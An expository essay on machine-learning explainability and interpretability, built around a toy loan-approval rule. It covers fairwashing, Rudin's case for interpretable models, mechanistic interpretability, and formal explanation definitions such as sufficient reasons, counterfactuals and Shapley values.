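Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question whether seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency. Some are practical. An organisation can bury the important facts under a mass of others, and a disclosure about a changing system soon goes out of date. Others concern power. Disclosure achieves little if nobody can act on it, and it puts the burden on individuals to find the information, interpret it and judge its significance.

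The principles partly meet this objection. They go beyond disclosure by requiring explanations that ordinary people can follow, and they combine explanation with a route to redress and a person responsible for providing it. But that person works for the bank, and the principles are voluntary, so an applicant who receives a good explanation but is refused reconsideration has no further remedy under them. Ananny and Crawford want people to examine the whole system, including the institutions and staff around the algorithm, and the Social Impact Statement covers only part of that.

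Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, raise a problem that would remain even if the bank cooperated fully. They distinguish two properties of models that people tend to confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people can't comprehend them in practice. It is *nonintuitive* if people can see which statistical relationships it relies on but can't sensibly explain why those relationships exist.

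They measure inscrutability by whether a person can correctly work out a model's outputs from its inputs in their head. This is harder if the model has many variables, if its output jumps suddenly, or if raising an input sometimes raises the output and sometimes lowers it. The bank's model is hardly inscrutable at all, because it has only three inputs and a "yes" to any of them never hurts an applicant.

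Now suppose training had produced a slightly different rule, which checks whether applicants type their names with capital letters instead of whether they have a guarantor. This rule is just as short. The bank can tell the applicant, truthfully and in non-technical terms, that she would have got the loan if she had capitalized her name. She now understands exactly how the model works but has no idea why capital letters should matter, or whether it is fair that they do.

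Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to judge a rule once it has been described to them. "We refused you because you missed payments" sounds reasonable because everyone can supply the missing argument. Intuition can recognise obviously good or bad rules, but machine learning is most valuable when it finds real patterns that nobody would have thought of, and those seem strange.

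Selbst and Barocas argue that limiting models to factors that cause the outcome would not guarantee rules that make sense, because causes can be just as strange as correlations, especially where human behaviour is involved. They recommend that developers explain how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. If the rule itself makes no sense to anyone, evidence that its developers took care may be the best justification available.

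This is a good objection to the explainability principle, because the capital-letters rule satisfies it. It is a weaker objection to the Social Impact Statement, which calls for some of the history that Selbst and Barocas want, such as why the developers collected their data. (Barocas helped write both the principle and the statement.) However, the statement doesn't require developers to justify the relationships that their model uses.

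### Fairwashing

The example so far assumes that the bank is honest. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) examines what a dishonest company could do. It defines fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair when they might not be. For example, a company could keep its unfair model secret, build a simpler model that imitates it but treats groups more equally, and present the simpler model as the explanation.

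An example shows why this can work. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. An imitation that rejects six of the men the bank approved and accepts six of the women the bank rejected would approve 54 men and 46 women. The gap falls to eight points, yet the imitation still agrees with the bank in 188 of 200 cases, or 94%.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets well known for their biases. One has census records of 32,561 Americans and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other has records of 6,167 offenders in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, as the black box. They used it to make decisions about a separate "suing group" of imaginary complainants who demand an explanation.

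Their program, LaundryML, searched for short lists of if-then rules with low values of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rule list and the black box give different answers. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. A dishonest company can raise β to make the explanation look fairer, or λ to make it shorter. The researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each dataset and generated 50 rule lists with each combination. They then chose the list that agreed most often with the black box, considering only lists with no more than half the black box's unfairness.

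| | Census data (sex) | Offender data (race) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the black box | 13 points | 17 points |
| Gap in the chosen rule list | 5.8 points | 8 points |
| Agreement with the black box | 90.8% | 74.8% |

They also ran FairML, an auditing tool that ranks inputs by their importance to a model's predictions. In the census data, sex was the second most important input to the black box but came last for the rule list. In the offender data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

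The census result is worrying, since an explanation that is right about nine people in ten would probably convince many of them. The offender result is weaker, because a quarter of that group could apply the rule list to themselves and get a different answer from the one they had received. If they compared answers, the deception might not last long. The explanations also tended to fit people outside the suing group slightly less well. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations would fool a human auditor.

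In a second experiment, the company answers each complaint separately. The researchers looked at 2,634 women in the census data whom the black box had rejected and who were in parts of the data where it treated men and women differently. For every one of them, LaundryML found a rule list that also rejected her but had no gap between men and women among people similar to her. A rule that rejects everyone similar to her would meet both conditions, so this is less remarkable than it sounds. But it shows that a person has little protection if an explanation only needs to match her own decision.

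The FairML results support the decision to separate auditability from explainability. An auditor who ran the tool on the company's explanation would conclude that sex hardly mattered, while one who could send test cases to the real model would find that it mattered a lot. FairML can show this without access to the model's internals.

A company may not even need an imitation to deceive people. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group. It could instead tell her that she would have got it with twice the income, which would give her no reason to suspect discrimination and so no chance to contest it. Both statements could be true of the model, so a rule against unfaithful explanations wouldn't stop the bank from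 choosing the one that hides the discrimination.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, conclude that explainable AI is of very little value to lawmakers who want transparency in automated decisions. They prefer interpretable models where appropriate, even though these may be less accurate. The applicant could read such a model and see for herself that its rule included her demographic group. Diakopoulos and colleagues had recommended that developers consider an interpretable model but did not require one.

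## Interpretability as a property of the model

Fairwashing is possible because the explanation and the model are separate objects, so a company can improve the explanation without changing the model. Many researchers prefer models that people can understand directly. They use "interpretable", like "accurate", to describe the model itself, so a later explanation cannot make an opaque model interpretable.

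In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that machine learning researchers often called one model more interpretable than another without saying what they meant, and concludes that "interpretability" covers several ideas. He distinguishes transparency, meaning some understanding of how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which can be useful without giving that understanding. He says transparency can concern the whole model, its parts or the procedure used to train it.

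### The whole, the parts and the training

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The imaginary bank's score is simulatable because checking an applicant takes one short sum.

Suppose the bank replaces its three facts with 1,000 and gives each one a weight. The model is still a sum and a threshold, but a clerk who needed ten seconds for each multiplication and addition would take nearly three hours to check one application, and probably still wouldn't know why the total came out as it did. A list of 5,000 if-then rules is also hard to follow. If the 4,000th rule decides the applicant's case, it does so only because none of the first 3,999 applied to her. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network could be more transparent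 than any of them if they are large enough.

Simulatability can mean that a person can follow a single prediction or that they can take in the whole model. A decision tree in which every applicant answers 20 yes/no questions can have more than a million endpoints. A clerk can easily follow one applicant's path, but nobody can take in the whole tree. Lipton also leaves readers to judge what counts as a "reasonable" time for simulating a model. He thinks human limits keep the disagreement to within several orders of magnitude, but that range could still include both a model with ten rules and one with ten thousand.

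A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The bank's inputs do, and each weight is the number of points that a fact earns. A stable income earns twice as many points as a guarantor, but that doesn't mean it matters exactly twice as much, because the model would make the same decisions with five points for a stable income, three for each of the other facts and a threshold of eight.

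A weight can even change sign when other inputs are added or removed. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also show who is old, very young or has a weak immune system. The bank could have the same problem if its staff mostly ask for a guarantor when something about an applicant worries them. A model whose inputs leave out what worried them might learn to subtract points for having a guarantor.

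*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on data they haven't seen yet. Lipton points out that they have no such guarantee for deep learning. In the bank's problem, each of the eight kinds of applicant gets a yes or a no, so only 256 rules are possible. A program could count each rule's mistakes on past loans and keep the one with the fewest, and anyone could check that it had done so. But a clerk who sees only the finished rule can't tell whether it came from that search or from a method nobody understands, so algorithmic transparency describes how the model was produced more than the model itself.

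Later researchers kept Lipton's terms but changed their meanings. Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges*, treat them as levels, so a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't imply this. If the bank bought its three facts from a data broker under the names V1, V2 and V3, a clerk could still calculate every decision without knowing what the inputs meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's scheme but defines algorithmic transparency as an open mathematical process from input to output. A neural network with published parameters arguably meets that definition, although deep learning is Lipton's main example of a method without algorithmic transparency.

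Lipton sees value in post hoc explanations. He notes that people's decisions have none of the three kinds of transparency, yet people still learn something from each other's explanations. Post hoc methods also let researchers study an opaque model without making it less accurate. But he worries that when developers optimise explanations to satisfy people, the explanations may be plausible but misleading. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination.

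### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin goes further than Lipton and wants people to stop using black boxes with added explanations for high-stakes decisions wherever they could use an interpretable model. Her best-known argument is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.

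If the bank uses a neural network with thousands of parameters, and an analyst proves that it computes "I and (P or G)", the bank may as well replace the network with that rule. If the rule instead matches the network for only 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false explanation, and neither the applicants nor the bank can tell which explanations are false.

This argument is convincing against imitations of a whole model, but less convincing against explanations that only claim to cover part of one. For example, "You would have got the loan with a guarantor" can be completely true of the bank's model, even though nobody could use that statement to replace the model.

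Rudin objects that partial explanations may leave out too much to be useful. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with the notices that come with credit scores. A customer might read in one notice that her low use of credit is good, and in another that she has too few accounts. She can't tell whether to borrow more or less, because she doesn't know how the score combines the two factors.

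A false explanation can also mislead the public. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her point is that an imitation can't show whether COMPAS depends on race while the formula is secret, and she isn't arguing that COMPAS is fair.

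Rudin also makes more practical arguments. If staff mistype 1% of the 130 or more facts that COMPAS needs about each person, over half of the questionnaires will contain a mistake. With exactly 130 independent entries the figure is 73%, compared with 3% for the bank's three entries. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they could see at once if the model were public and readable.

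Readable models can also expose errors in what they have learned. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern existed in the data because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the model to prioritize patients would have taken that treatment away from them. A doctor who saw asthma in a short list of factors that lower risk would probably question it.

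Rudin defines an interpretable model as one whose form obeys some constraint, so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. She thinks the right constraint varies from field to field. For logical rules, she suggests searching for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ (lambda) sets the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01 and size is the number of conditions, each condition has to prevent at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. The bank's rule has three conditions, and "approve if I" has one. The search would choose the shorter rule if payment records and guarantors together improved accuracy by less than two points.

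Finding the best rule list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Modern methods can do this for some real problems. CORELS found its three rules for predicting re-arrest in under a minute. Rudin admits that interpretable models generally take more work and more knowledge of the subject than black boxes. They are also harder to sell, since few customers would pay for each prediction when they could apply the three rules themselves.

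### Do interpretable models predict less well?

These points would matter less if interpretable models made many more mistakes, since a patient may reasonably prefer an accurate diagnosis to one she can follow. DARPA assumed this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in its notional chart.

Rudin thinks the chart did harm, because researchers who believe in the trade-off don't try to build interpretable models. She questions what comparison could have produced it, since it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. The chart also seems to be based on the assumption that everybody works with a fixed dataset. In practice, people look at the results, find problems in the data and try again, which is easier with a model they can read. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to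 the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. For many datasets, very different methods predict about equally well, which suggests that many good models exist. She calls the models nearly as accurate as the best one the *Rashomon set*. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This doesn't prove that a simple model exists for any particular problem, and Rudin says only that one often does.

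Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* reported the launch of the credit-scoring company FICO's Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in December 2017. FICO released anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000 secured on their homes. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years.

The description of FICO's challenge, reproduced on the dataset-hosting website OpenML, asks for models with "both high accuracy and explainability". It also asks for a written account of how the trained model functions, which might cover the most important variables, the model's logic or the relationship between inputs and predictions. A team could meet those terms with or without a black box. Rudin writes that FICO told entrants to create a black box and explain it afterwards, but the published goal does not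 include that instruction. The paper on her own team's entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018), says more cautiously that the guidelines did not necessarily ask for a globally interpretable model.

The team, based mainly at Duke University, built one anyway. It sorted the 23 facts about each applicant into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has its own small model, which adds up points and converts the total into a probability of default:

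*r*<sub>k</sub> = σ(*b*<sub>k</sub> + points for the facts in group *k*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and *b*<sub>k</sub> is a constant. The full model then combines the ten probabilities in the same way:

*r* = σ(*b* + α<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>10</sub>*r*<sub>10</sub>)

Each α is the weight of one group. One of the facts is a risk score from outside the application, on which higher is better. A score below 64 adds 1.799 points towards default, and a score of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The team made sure that a better outside score could never increase the predicted risk, and put similar constraints on other facts. The bank's model has the same property.

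In their later paper, Chen and colleagues compared this model with many others on roughly 10,000 applications. They trained each one on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different splits. They also tested the other models separately on the original numbers and on the yes/no features they had made for their own model (such as "outside score below 64").

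| Model | Accuracy with yes/no facts | Accuracy with original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Duke team's model | 73.8% | not applicable |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 73.2% | 70.9% |
| Neural network with two layers | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 67.4% |
| CART, the decision-tree method from 1984 | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

The results varied by about two percentage points from one split to the next, so the differences at the top of the table mean little. The interpretable model did no worse than the others. Preparing the data well made more difference than the choice between XGBoost and a neural network, which fits Rudin's experience in New York. But the Duke team ran the comparison itself, and a specialist in neural networks might have got better results from them. None of the models predicted very well. About half of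 the people in the data defaulted, so a coin toss would be right half the time, and the best model was wrong about one person in four.

FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. The winning team scored highest in an evaluation of how long the explanations took to go through and how useful they were to a data scientist who hadn't seen the model's prediction. The Duke team received a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award.

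By Lipton's standards the Duke model is clearly decomposable, and Chen and colleagues say it is interpretable because it is divided into smaller scores. It is less clear whether the model is simulatable. The outside risk score alone has eight possible point values, including three for different kinds of missing data, and few people can calculate σ in their heads. Someone who uses "interpretable" to mean "simulatable" could fairly say that the challenge showed nothing about interpretable models.

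### How far the result extends

The credit data suited Rudin's argument because each of its 23 features already meant something to people. She limits her claim about accuracy mainly to data of this kind. A photograph consists of millions of pixels, and even a short rule about individual pixels would be useless.

For images, Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. The network uses these comparisons to make the classification, not to explain it afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity, so a birdwatcher can see that it matched two heads without knowing what made them similar.

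Large language models are harder still, and researchers disagree about whether interpretable versions exist. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) favours interpretable models when they are feasible but says that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable design. Post hoc methods are then often the only option. Rudin co-wrote the paper, so the disagreement isn't between her supporters and her opponents. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) calls the trade-off between interpretability and performance "an artefact of model design" and reports interpretable language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones.

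These positions are compatible if the new designs also turn out to work for the largest models. For credit decisions like FICO's, the evidence favours Rudin, and a bank that wants to use a black box should have to show what it gains. For the language models people use every day, the choice between an interpretable model and a black box doesn't yet exist in practice, because the most capable ones are opaque networks.

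### Looking for the mechanism inside a trained network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is an attempt to understand how such networks compute their outputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify it as post hoc because the work starts after training. But it is closer to Rudin's view than most post hoc methods are, because it studies the model's own computation rather than a second model that imitates the first.

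A neural network consists of artificial neurons, each of which combines numbers from other neurons and passes on a result. Researchers look for *features*, things the network represents internally, such as a curve or a person's name, and for *circuits*, parts of the network that together carry out some task. They can't just label each neuron, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split the first one's internal activity into more recognisable pieces.

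Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. In 2021 Olah and colleagues, by then at Anthropic, compared the work to turning a finished program back into readable source code.

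Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in current use:

- research that discovers the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into outputs
- any research that describes a network's internals
- research by people from the community that grew up around Olah's work
- any research on interpretability in AI, especially in language models

The first meaning is the strictest of the four. It excludes experiments that only compare inputs with outputs or only find a correlation between internal activity and some property of the input. If researchers find a neuron that is active whenever an applicant has a guarantor, their finding counts as mechanistic in the second sense. To count in the first, they would have to change the neuron's activity and show that this changes the decision. The third meaning depends on who did the research, so two teams could run the same experiment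 and only one would be doing mechanistic interpretability.

Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, under which an explanation has to trace the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the field's early work. One well-known discovery, the *induction head*, is a component that helps a language model continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", it finds an earlier "A" and the "B" that followed it, which helps the model predict "B". Under the stricter definition, researchers would also have to explain how the model detected the repeating pattern and how it turned the induction head's output into a prediction.

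Since then, groups have continued to state different goals for the field. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) say the aim is to extract algorithms that people can understand, and that an explanation must state both the algorithm and where in the network it runs. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability only as the analysis of internal computations. They also separate research that promises useful explanations from research that aims at a scientific understanding of deep learning, and mainly criticize the former. In 2026, DARPA requested testable claims about which mechanisms cause a decision, which is closer to the strict causal sense.

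Most researchers don't formally define what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 19% concerned mechanistic interpretability, and only 11% of all 617 papers contained any such definition. These figures are approximate, because the team agreed with 88% of the 25 answers it checked by hand.

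### When has somebody understood a circuit?

The bank's rule shows why this is difficult, even for a very small network. A network could compute the rule in at least two ways:

1. Work out "P or G", then check whether the applicant also has a stable income.
2. Work out "I and P" and "I and G" separately, then approve if either is true.

Both methods give the same decision for all eight kinds of applicant, so researchers can tell them apart only by examining the steps between input and output.

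One test is to copy internal activity from one case into another. The bank also refuses a man who has a guarantor but no stable income. In the first method, the step "P or G" is true for him and false for the applicant. If researchers copy the activity for that step from his case into hers, the network should approve her, because she has the income and the network behaves as if she had a guarantor. In the second method, both intermediate steps are false for both people, so copying them should change nothing.

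*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the proposed algorithm predicts. A perfect score is much better evidence than matching outputs, partly because researchers must say which neurons carry out each step.

A simpler test is to delete everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether what remains still does the job. The *circuit error* is the share of inputs for which the circuit and the full network disagree:

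circuit error = 1 − (inputs with the same output ÷ all inputs)

Analyst A's and Analyst B's imitations looked equally good by this same measure of agreement. Unlike those imitations, a circuit is part of the network, so at least it can't rely on something the network has never computed.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether tests like these pick out a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check an enormous number of candidate explanations. The first network had two layers of three neurons each between its inputs and output, and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

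To find where the network computes "exclusive or", they listed every possible circuit in it and ran each one on its own. Eighty-five circuits computed the function perfectly. They then looked for every way to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logical operations such as "and" and "or", consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

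They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. They tried only two algorithms, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different placements. Both could succeed, even though the swap involving the man with the guarantor was supposed to tell two methods apart, because the result of a swap depends on which neurons the researchers copy. In the same network, one group of neurons may respond as the first algorithm predicts and another as the second predicts.

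The problem grew quickly with network size. As the researchers widened the two layers from two neurons each to five each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling after about four tasks.

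The huge totals need careful interpretation. Two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which may not matter to someone who only wants to know what the network computes. Explanations that disagree about the role of just one neuron also count separately. On the other hand, the researchers ignored trivial differences such as swapping the labels 0 and 1, and in the larger experiments left out many circuits to save time.

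It is also uncertain whether large language models have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues tested a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers, so the full network has either at least that many circuits or none. They acknowledge that these are toy examples, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

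Circuit error is a formal test, so any two people who apply it to the first network would have to accept the same 85 circuits. People who use the same formal definition can therefore agree on whether an explanation passes and still disagree about how the model works.

Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what people want the explanation for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A bank that only wants to predict its network's decisions could likewise use any explanation that fits. If it wants to repair the network so that guarantors no longer affect those decisions, it needs to know which neurons to change, and two explanations that fit equally well may identify different neurons.

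Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues think stricter tests might. One would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. Another approach is to evaluate each explanation with several kinds of test instead of a single score. Neither guarantees that only one explanation will remain.

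## Explanation as a mathematical object

Circuit error is a formal test of a claim about a network's internal workings. Other researchers want equally strict definitions of the explanations people receive, such as a bank's reason for refusing a loan. They treat an explanation as something anyone can calculate from a model *f* and an input *x*, so that people can settle disputes about it by checking the calculation.

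In the imaginary bank example, each applicant is a list of three facts in the order income, payments, guarantor, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The refused applicant is *x* = (1, 0, 0), so *f*(*x*) = 0. The model approves only three of the eight possible applicants: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

### Sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and from which no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. Darwiche and Hirth (2020) build a theory of explanation on this idea in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), other researchers call sufficient reasons "PI-explanations" or "abductive explanations".

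Her missed payments and lack of a guarantor are together a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the bank refuses both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Missed payments alone are not sufficient, because the bank approves (1, 0, 1), and neither is the lack of a guarantor, because it approves (1, 1, 0). Adding her stable income to either fact is still not sufficient, since both approved applicants also have a stable income, so she has exactly one sufficient reason.

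Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. The bank refused one customer because she had missed payments and had no guarantor. The word doesn't apply to the approval of a customer with an income, a clean record and a guarantor, since he has two sufficient reasons: his income with his clean record, and his income with his guarantor. Joining them with "or" gives what Darwiche and Hirth call the complete reason, which in his case is the bank's whole rule.

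The definition of "even if" is stricter than ordinary speech. It rules out telling the applicant, as seems natural, "The bank would have refused you even if you had no stable income, because you had missed payments and no guarantor." Without a stable income, the bank would have a second sufficient reason to refuse her, so "because" would no longer apply.

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other facts, including combinations that never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) points out that this can make explanations needlessly long and hard to interpret. Suppose nobody in the bank's city will act as guarantor for someone who has missed payments. Then the applicant (1, 0, 1) doesn't exist, and "you missed payments" becomes a sufficient reason by itself. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*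 (2021) shows how to build this background knowledge into the definition and proves that doing so never makes the shortest reason longer.

### Counterfactuals

The counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a different decision:

*x*\* = argmin *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = 1

Here *d* measures the distance between two applicants, and "argmin" means the *x*′ that makes this distance smallest. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses using such explanations to understand decisions, contest them and change future ones.

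If *d* counts the facts that differ, a clean payment record (1, 1, 0) and a guarantor (1, 0, 1) are both at a distance of one. If *d* counts the months a change would take, the guarantor is probably much closer, since missed payments can stay on a record for years. Two people therefore need to agree on *d* to agree on which change is closest.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, list nine properties that people might want from a method for producing counterfactuals, and prove which of them are compatible. For instance, no method can meet all three of these requirements: always report something, name only things that would have to be different, and guarantee that the named changes work whatever else is true of the person. Getting a guarantor, having a clean payment record, or even both together would work for the applicant only while she has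 a stable income. A method that had to give advice that works regardless of income would therefore have nothing to report.

Amgoud and Cooper find five fundamentally different types of counterfactual. Nearly all existing methods produce only the familiar type, a change that would reverse the decision if everything else about the person stayed the same. They call this a "sufficient reason", meaning a change sufficient to alter the decision, whereas Darwiche and Hirth use the same term for what keeps the decision as it is.

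### Shapley values

Shapley values are a kind of feature attribution. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation the facts take the place of the players, and the "winnings" are the difference between the model's output for this person and its output for some comparison. For a model with *n* facts, the value of fact *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

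The sum runs over every set *S* of facts that doesn't include *i*, and |S| is the number of facts in *S*. v(S) is the average output when the facts in *S* have the applicant's values and the others vary. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

In practice, this means revealing the applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each one changes the average, and then averaging over every order. Suppose all eight combinations of facts are equally likely. Before anyone knows anything about the applicant, the average approval is 3/8. Learning that she has a stable income raises it to 3/4, learning that she has missed payments lowers it to 1/2, and learning that she has no guarantor lowers it to 0. There are six possible orders:

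| Order of revealing | Average approval at each step | Income | Payments | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, payments, guarantor | 3/8, 3/4, 1/2, 0 | +3/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| income, guarantor, payments | 3/8, 3/4, 1/2, 0 | +3/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| payments, income, guarantor | 3/8, 1/4, 1/2, 0 | +1/4 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| payments, guarantor, income | 3/8, 1/4, 0, 0 | 0 | −1/8 | −1/4 |
| guarantor, income, payments | 3/8, 1/4, 1/2, 0 | +1/4 | −1/2 | −1/8 |
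| guarantor, payments, income | 3/8, 1/4, 0, 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

The three values add up to −3/8, which is exactly the gap between her decision (0) and the average (3/8).

The formula does not require all eight combinations to be equally likely, or the comparison to be an average. The bank could instead compare her with one particular applicant, using that person's values for the facts not yet revealed.

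| Comparison | Its approval | Income | Payments | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations, equally likely | 3/8 | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 | −3/8 |
| An applicant with all three facts in their favour | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| An applicant with none in their favour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her income explains nothing when she is compared with the ideal applicant, because both of them have it. When she is compared with the applicant who has nothing in their favour, none of the facts about her explains anything, because the bank refuses both people. Each row is correct, so a bank that wanted to give an unhelpful explanation could choose the last one. Real tools also make different comparisons. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes that SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, compares with the training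 data, while Integrated Gradients compares with a single example, usually one with every input set to zero.

### Three correct answers

| Definition | Answer for the applicant | Question it answers | What people must choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | Missed payments and no guarantor | Which of her facts guaranteed the refusal? | Which combinations of facts are possible |
| Counterfactual | A clean payment record, or a guarantor | What would have had to be different? | How to measure distance |
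| Shapley values | Income +5/24, payments −7/24, guarantor −7/24 | How much did each fact move the output away from the comparison? | What to compare her with |

Using the answer to one question to answer another leads to mistakes. The applicant's income appears in no sufficient reason for the refusal, yet it has a Shapley value of +5/24. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that such results make Shapley values misleading, because they give importance to features that are irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one. This happens with other yes/no rules, though not in this applicant's case.

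"Refutation" seems too strong. A stable income does raise an applicant's chances with this bank, and its Shapley value of +5/24 reflects that. The proof refutes only the common assumption that a feature with a large Shapley value is the reason for the decision.

### How hard the answers are to find

Anyone can find these answers for the bank's model by checking eight cases. With 23 yes/no facts there are more than eight million cases, and with 130 there are about 10<sup>39</sup>, which is too many to check. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability in terms of this difficulty. In its definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question if a computer needs fundamentally less work to answer the question in the worst case.

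They compare decision trees (and a slightly more general kind of diagram), weighted sums with a threshold (like the bank's score), and neural networks. In the table, "easy" means there is a method whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries have no such method if standard but unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP hold. The terms in brackets are the technical names for the degree of difficulty.

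| Question | Decision trees | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* facts change the decision? | easy | easy | hard (NP-complete) |
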